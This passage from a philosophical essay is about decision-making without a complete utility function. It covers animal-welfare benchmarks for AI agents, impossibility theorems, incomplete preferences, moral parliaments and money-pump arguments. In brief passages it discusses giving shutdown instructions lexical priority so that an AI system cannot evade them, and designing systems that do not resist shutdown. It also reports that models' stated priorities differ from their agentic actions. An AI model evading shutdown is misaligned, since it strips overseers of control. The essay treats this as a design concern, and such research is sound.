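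*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reviews newer tests of what models write. ANIMA scores moral reasoning about animals on thirteen dimensions, using both direct ethical questions and neutral requests that have consequences for animals. MANTA uses everyday questions that implicitly involve animals' interests to see whether a model raises the issue unprompted, then applies three rounds of scripted pressure to see whether it keeps its position. On SpeciesismBench, leading models recognised speciesist statements, those that discount animals because of their species, but rarely condemned them.

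As with Maria, it's hard to infer w from results like these. A model that recognises a claim as speciesist without condemning it might give hens little weight, or it might have learned to avoid taking sides on contested questions.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* points out that all these tests score text and don't show whether concern for animals affects what a model does when it has tools, so it tests models as agents. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will pay to avoid killing animals. A price is closer to what the planner needs than a score for moral reasoning, because it puts an animal's life on the same scale as something else. But the price would also depend on how much the agent cared about its budget.

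A language model's words and actions probably differ. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which isn't specifically about animals, has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, each involving a conflict between values. It gave four mainstream models matching items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the same model showed very different priorities in the two forms. So a language model may not have a single w, and a planner who wanted to copy its w would have to choose between what the model writes about hens and how it treats them.

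The tests of animal welfare wouldn't give her v either. Two models could get identical scores on every question about animals even if one gave digital minds no weight and the other gave them the same weight as humans. Testers could add questions about digital minds, but a model's answers would reflect the text and feedback it learned from, and the people who produced those disagree about whether such minds would count.

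## Choosing without a single complete utility function

The planner has to fund something even if she never finds a function that ranks every pair of worlds. Eckersley thinks some AI systems shouldn't have such a function. His examples include autonomous weapons, tools that estimate the risk a defendant poses to society, and systems that allocate doctors' time. Choosing such a function means giving up one of Arrhenius's conditions, and Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into high-stakes systems while people disagree about it.

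Learning the function from people doesn't avoid the problem. If supervisors compare the four worlds from the earlier cycle two at a time, they may well prefer world 2 to world 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 3 and 1 to 4. A network that gives each world a single number will get at least one of these comparisons wrong, however long it trains. Eckersley would build uncertainty into the objective, either by leaving some pairs of worlds unranked or by assigning probabilities to rankings.

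### Why one gap is never enough

If the planner's ranking is transitive, she cannot escape the cycle by declining to compare worlds 1 and 4. Suppose she accepts that world 2 is at least as good as world 1, that world 3 is at least as good as world 2, and that world 4 is better than world 3. Together, these comparisons imply that world 4 is better than world 1, which the Quality Condition forbids.

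The same thing happens whichever comparison she leaves open, and however many worlds are in the circle. The other comparisons form a chain between the two worlds she wanted to leave unranked, so transitivity ranks them. She therefore has to leave at least two comparisons open, which is Eckersley's theorem.

Two gaps in the planner's ranking can be enough. She can rank world 2 above world 1 and world 4 above world 3, and leave every comparison between the two pairs open. She then accepts neither the comparisons that Inequality Aversion and the Quality Condition require in these cases nor the opposite ones. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction", which is generous, because both conditions require one world to be at least as good as another, and an unranked pair doesn't meet that requirement. Dominance Addition is easier to accommodate, because leaving worlds 1 and 2 unranked fully satisfies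 its weaker form.

A system with gaps in its ranking of options also needs a way to act when it reaches one. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, or look for a clearly better option, but he considers none of these ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences, which the system may be unable to rank against those of the other options.

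### Probabilities over rankings

Eckersley's other proposal is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that world A is better than world B. This makes sense if there is a correct complete ranking but nobody knows what it is.

Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions. The probabilities of violating each condition must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or higher. For a circle of n conditions, the limit is 1/n. The planner can reach this limit by giving each of these rankings a probability of 25%:

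| Worlds from best to worst | Condition violated |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | Dominance Addition |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Inequality Aversion |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | Quality Condition |

Each condition now has a 75% chance of being right, but each world has only a 25% chance of being best. Choosing the world most likely to be best therefore gives a four-way tie. Choosing the likelier winner of each pair also fails to settle the choice, because it leads from world 1 to 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. Eckersley also suggests a rule that the system act only if the leading option is ahead by some margin and otherwise ask for supervision, which it would have to do here.

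These probabilities are about how worlds rank, so they don't show how much better one world is than another. If the planner adds that information and maximises expected value, she has a single complete function again, and the impossibility theorems apply to it. The proposal therefore avoids a strict objective only if the system uses some other decision rule.

### Sets of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether it is appropriate to treat preferences as complete. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, examine the main alternative, which uses a set of utility functions instead of one. An option is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. If one function gives the first option a higher value and another function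 gives the second a higher value, the options are unranked.

Suppose the planner accepts every value of w from 0.01 to 0.5. Option A is still worth 10, but option B is worth 100w, which ranges from 1 to 50, so she can't rank the two. Option D gives the same gain to 100 humans and 500 hens, so it is worth 100 × 0.1 + 500 × 0.1 × w = 10 + 50w.

| w | Option A | Option B | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|
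| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 35 |

Option D beats A for every w in the range. It beats B only if 10 + 50w is more than 100w, which means w must be below 0.2. So the planner should reject A, and may choose either B or D. In general, she should reject any option that another available option beats on every function in the set, and may choose any of the rest. To confirm that D beats A across the whole range, she only has to check the two ends, because each option's value changes in a straight line as w changes.

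An unranked pair is different from a tied pair. If A and B were equally good, helping one more human would make A better than B. But 101 humans are worth 10.1, and B is still worth more than that for some values of w and less for others, so the pair remains unranked.

This difference matters for value learning. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that developers usually train language models on forced choices between two answers, so a person who can't compare them has no way to say so. She might choose A today and B tomorrow, and the learner would treat this as a mistake even though she may have made none. Benavoli and colleagues argue that an AI system should be able to represent incomplete preferences. The planner could make this possible by having the system learn several utility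 functions.

McCarthy and colleagues show that an incomplete ranking of gambles has a matching set of functions only if it satisfies independence and a continuity condition, and that these conditions aren't always sufficient. They are sufficient if the gambles have countable dimension, which is true of gambles with finitely many results drawn from a numbered list of worlds. So a planner whose worlds all have finite descriptions can use this method if her ranking meets the two conditions. The continuity condition excludes strict lexical views.

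One can also think of the set as a committee. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) treats an incomplete ranking as the comparisons on which a family of complete rankings agrees, and gives environmental policy and healthcare as areas where a decision-maker might be several agents. If each member of the planner's committee had a different w between 0.01 and 0.5, they would all vote for D over A.

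### A coin flip that every function favours

Suppose option E gives the same gain to 40 humans and 750 hens, so it is worth 4 + 75w. It looks like a sensible compromise. B beats it only when w is above 0.16, and D only when w is below 0.24, so neither beats it throughout the range.

But a fair coin flip between B and D has an expected value of 5 + 75w, which is 1 more than the value of E at every w. The coin flip is therefore better than E on all the planner's functions, although neither B nor D alone is better than E on all of them.

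In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) finds it implausible that someone could prefer a gamble to what she has while preferring none of its possible results to what she has. In his example, a consumer can't compare what she has with gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or with gaining four oranges and losing two apples. A coin flip between these trades gives her an average gain of one apple and one orange, so it seems worth taking, but she prefers neither trade to what she has now. Lederman proposes Negative Dominance, a principle under which one gamble can be better than another only if at least one possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete in enough ways, and shows that a theory with Negative Dominance and only a weaker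 form of independence is consistent.

Whether the planner should accept this principle depends on why she can't rank the options. If w has a correct value that she doesn't know, the coin flip is better in expectation than E whatever that value is, so she should take it. If a human's gain and a hen's gain are incomparable, Lederman's argument is much stronger, because the planner would be giving up E for a result that certainly won't be better than E.

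Even without independence, some comparisons between gambles should be uncontroversial. If the planner improves both prizes in a coin flip, the new gamble seems better even if she can't compare the prizes with each other. Lederman's theory allows this, but a stronger principle that the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed doesn't. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) is the most recent research on the underlying idea, stochastic dominance.

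### Dividing weight between moral theories

The planner may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. A common approach is to give each theory a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value across theories. The Global Priorities Institute lists as an open question how to handle this uncertainty when theories give different importance to long-term effects.

Suppose she gives a 70% chance to a theory on which only humans matter and a 30% chance to one on which w is 0.5. Option A is worth 10 on both theories. Option B is worth 0 on the first and 50 on the second, so its expected value is 15. Option D is worth 10 and 35, so it has the highest expected value, 17.5. But if she doubles every number in the second theory, B rises to 30 and D only to 28, so B is best. The second theory still ranks the options as before, so the result depends on a choice of scale.

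In this example she could fix the scale by holding the value of the human gains constant, but that method fails if one of the theories is about rights and doesn't assign amounts of value.

A moral parliament avoids this by giving each theory a number of delegates, who then vote or bargain. If the first theory has 70 delegates and the second has 30, D beats A without anyone comparing the theories' units, because the first group is indifferent between the two options and the second prefers D.

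Simple majority voting can also ignore large losses to a minority. If D helped only 99 humans and 500 hens, the 70 delegates would choose A to help one more human, and the 500 hens would go without help. Allowing delegates to trade votes might prevent this, because the majority could concede this vote in return for support on an issue it cares about more. Delegates would then have to judge how much each issue matters on their own theory, but they wouldn't need a scale shared by all theories.

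Eckersley objects that parliaments still contain a version of the exchange-rate problem and don't escape the impossibility results. The four rankings above show why. If each had 25 of the 100 delegates, world 2 would beat world 1, world 3 would beat world 2, world 4 would beat world 3, and world 1 would beat world 4, each by 75 votes to 25. The winner would depend on the order of the votes. If the parliament started with worlds 1 and 2 and put each winner against the next world, it would choose world 4. If it started with worlds 2 and 3 and left world 1 until last, it would choose world 1.

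A planner could accept this if she only wanted a fair way to make today's decision, but it is a more serious defect if she wanted to use the parliament to find out which world is best.

### Rights and limits on trade-offs

The planner can also rule out some actions before comparing benefits. If every being with moral status has a right not to be tormented for the benefit of others, she doesn't need to work out w or v to reject a project that would violate that right. She would still have to choose among the permitted projects, which might include A, B and D.

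An absolute right has the same difficulty with small risks as the strict lexical views discussed earlier. A rule could instead forbid any project with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a human. Two projects with a 1 in 1,500 chance each would then be allowed separately but forbidden as a single project, because the combined chance would be about 1 in 750. It is hard to believe that putting two projects in the same budget makes them wrong.

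Alternatively, a right could give way once enough is at stake. The planner might allow a serious harm to one being if it prevented a loss of 1,000 human units to others. But if the others are hens, she has to know w to tell whether their loss reaches that threshold, so she again has to compare welfare when the stakes are highest.

Strict priority may work better for instructions than for harms. Benavoli and colleagues propose that a shutdown instruction take lexical priority over an AI system's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could justify evading it. It is usually clear whether somebody has given such an instruction, whereas the chance that a project will harm somebody can be anything from almost zero to almost one.

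### Precautions for beings that might be sentient

Precautionary procedures start from the evidence that a being might be sentient and don't require an estimate of its welfare range. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch argues for precautions that are proportionate to the risks, and proposes that panels of ordinary citizens judge what is proportionate. In *The Moral Circle*, Sebo argues that we should give at least some moral consideration to any being that has a non-negligible chance of mattering.

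The hens in option B easily qualify, so a planner following either approach couldn't ignore them just because w might be as low as 0.01. For the copies in option C, she could start with steps that take little effort and make sense whether v turns out to be 0.001 or 1, such as checking the program for markers of sentience before running 10,000 copies of it.

The procedures are less helpful when precautions are expensive. A citizens' panel choosing whether to fund A or B would have to decide whether improving the lives of 1,000 hens is worth giving up the benefits to 100 humans. Choosing B as the better option would commit the panel to a w above 0.1 on the planner's arithmetic, however it reached that choice. Its members could still agree on the decision without agreeing on an exact value for w, and they could reconsider the decision when better evidence arrived.

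### The case for filling the gaps

Incomplete preferences might let the planner make a series of choices that leaves her worse off. Suppose she has assigned her budget to option A and is offered B instead. She may accept, because A isn't better than B. She is then offered a version of A that helps only 99 humans. It is worth 9.9, so she can't rank it against B either, and she may accept again. If she does, she helps 99 humans when she could have helped 100. This can happen even if she knew about both offers from the start. With a single utility function, at least one of the swaps would have been a loss, and she would have refused it.

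The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences needn't imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. His example was an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he reverses this view and claims that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

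The planner could avoid the loss above by refusing either swap, and her preferences allow this. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs a case in which preferences like hers seem to force her into a loss. In the planner's version, she knows that she will get up to four offers. Accepting any offer ends the series, and she keeps A if she refuses them all.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
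|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 humans | Offer 2 |
| 2 | 98 humans | Offer 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 hens | Offer 4 |
| 4 | 999 hens | 100 humans |

She reasons backwards from the last offer and follows a precautionary rule of never choosing an option that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better.

1. At offer 4, she can't rank 999 hens against 100 humans, so she might choose either.
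2. At offer 3, refusing might leave her with 999 hens, which is worse than 1,000, and can't get her anything better than 1,000. So she would accept.
3. At offer 2, she can't rank 98 humans against 1,000 hens, so she might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with 98 humans, which is worse than 99, and can't get her anything better than 99. So she accepts.

She ends up helping 99 humans, although refusing every offer would have let her help 100.

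Gustafsson also argues that completeness doesn't require a person to rank all her options in advance. Her preferences are complete if she has a way to rank any two options when she compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This is a good reply to the objection that an open class contains too many beings to rank in advance. But the planner doesn't yet have a method for ranking hens against humans, let alone unfamiliar programs.

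A more general defence is that any consistent pattern of choice can be described as maximising something. If the planner follows a fixed plan, an observer could assign that plan a utility of 1 and every other plan a utility of 0. On this view, she has a utility function whether she wants one or not, so she might as well choose it deliberately.

### Avoiding the loss without a complete ranking

*There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't address the consequences of violating its conditions. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pump arguments rely on further assumptions that someone with incomplete preferences can reject.

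The planner could adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In Gustafsson's case, refusing 1,000 hens at offer 3 would rule out choosing 999 hens at offer 4, so she would keep 100 humans. Refusing 99 humans at offer 1 would rule out choosing 98 humans at offer 2. She can therefore see from the start that refusing the first offer will lead to either 1,000 hens or 100 humans. Neither is worse than 99 humans and one is better, so Gustafsson's own precautionary rule now requires her to refuse.

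The policy never makes her choose an option she thinks is worse than the alternative, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. It only settles choices her preferences leave open.

Gustafsson would reject it because he thinks only the options still available should affect a choice. By offer 4, the 1,000 hens are no longer available, and regretting them looks like worrying about a sunk cost. That is a good objection to letting the past override a preference, but it is less convincing when the planner has no preference between the remaining options, because she can then use any tie-breaker, including one that prevents an avoidable loss.

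*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes the reply more precise. Its rule lets an agent follow any acceptable plan as long as the agent has never preferred another acceptable plan to it. The paper proves that this rule prevents both losses the agent would be forced to take and losses it would merely be allowed to take, including in many cases of uncertainty.

Following such a policy might gradually fill the gaps in the planner's ranking. Suppose she turns down option A for B, and later gets an unexpected choice between 99 humans and 1,000 hens. Her policy rules out the 99 humans because she has already refused 100, so she has to choose the hens, as if she had ranked them higher. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, her choices can't fill gaps this way if no new options appear. If new options do appear, her choices can only ever complete part of the ranking, and the limit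 depends on how many options are all incomparable with one another. A planner with an open class of moral patients should expect new options, so her early decisions could constrain later ones.

In a discussion of the post, a critic objects that once the agent picks a plan, it will behave as if its preferences were complete. The reply is that what an agent chooses is different from what it was permitted to choose. If the planner chooses B from A, B and D today, she might choose D from the same list next year, so we can't infer that she prefers B. The critic was concerned with designing AI systems that don't resist being shut down, where actual behaviour matters more than which plans were permitted. The distinction is more useful to the planner because she wants to know which options she can justify.

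A function that gives 1 to whatever she does would let us say she is maximising something, but it can't help her choose between B and D, because nobody can write it down until she has chosen.

People's actual choices may be harder to describe. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok found a weaker consistency condition that allows choices to reflect incomplete preferences. The paper's own data show departures from both completeness and transitivity, and it reports that nobody has tested a model of choice under uncertainty that allows both departures.

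These replies also affect the other conditions for a utility function, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness and so don't apply to someone who rejects it. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons why someone might be unable to compare a career in law with one as a clarinettist. She might have no preference between them, or it might be indeterminate which preference she has. The paper argues that the standard money pump for transitivity fails in the first case but works in the second.

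### Deciding who counts anyway

The planner still has to decide which beings to include under any of these methods. If every function in her set gives fish a weight of zero, effects on fish count for nothing in the unanimous choice of D over A, just as they would under a single function that gave fish zero weight.

The planner could add functions that give weight to every being that might matter, but she could then rank fewer options. Suppose option D needs scheduling software with 1,000 copies of an unfamiliar program, and running it might harm each copy by a tenth of its range. If she accepts any v from 0 to 1 for this program, the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 100 human units. Option D then no longer beats A on every function, even though it benefits the same humans as A and 500 hens as well. Most modern projects use software, so she might soon be able to rank hardly any options. To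 get a recommendation, she would have to accept fewer values of v or exclude the program.

Calculating expected value across theories requires a probability that such programs count, and using a parliament requires deciding whether a theory that includes them gets any delegates. A theory of rights has to specify who has them. Demski's proposal to value events directly has the same problem, because the planner can't value the event "somebody is tormented" until she knows what counts as somebody.

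Precautionary procedures come closest to letting her postpone the decision. She can put the program on a list for investigation, limit how many copies run in the meantime, and revise the list as she learns more. But she still needs a standard for what goes on the list. If that standard is possible sentience, the list will never include a program that has goals but certainly feels nothing.
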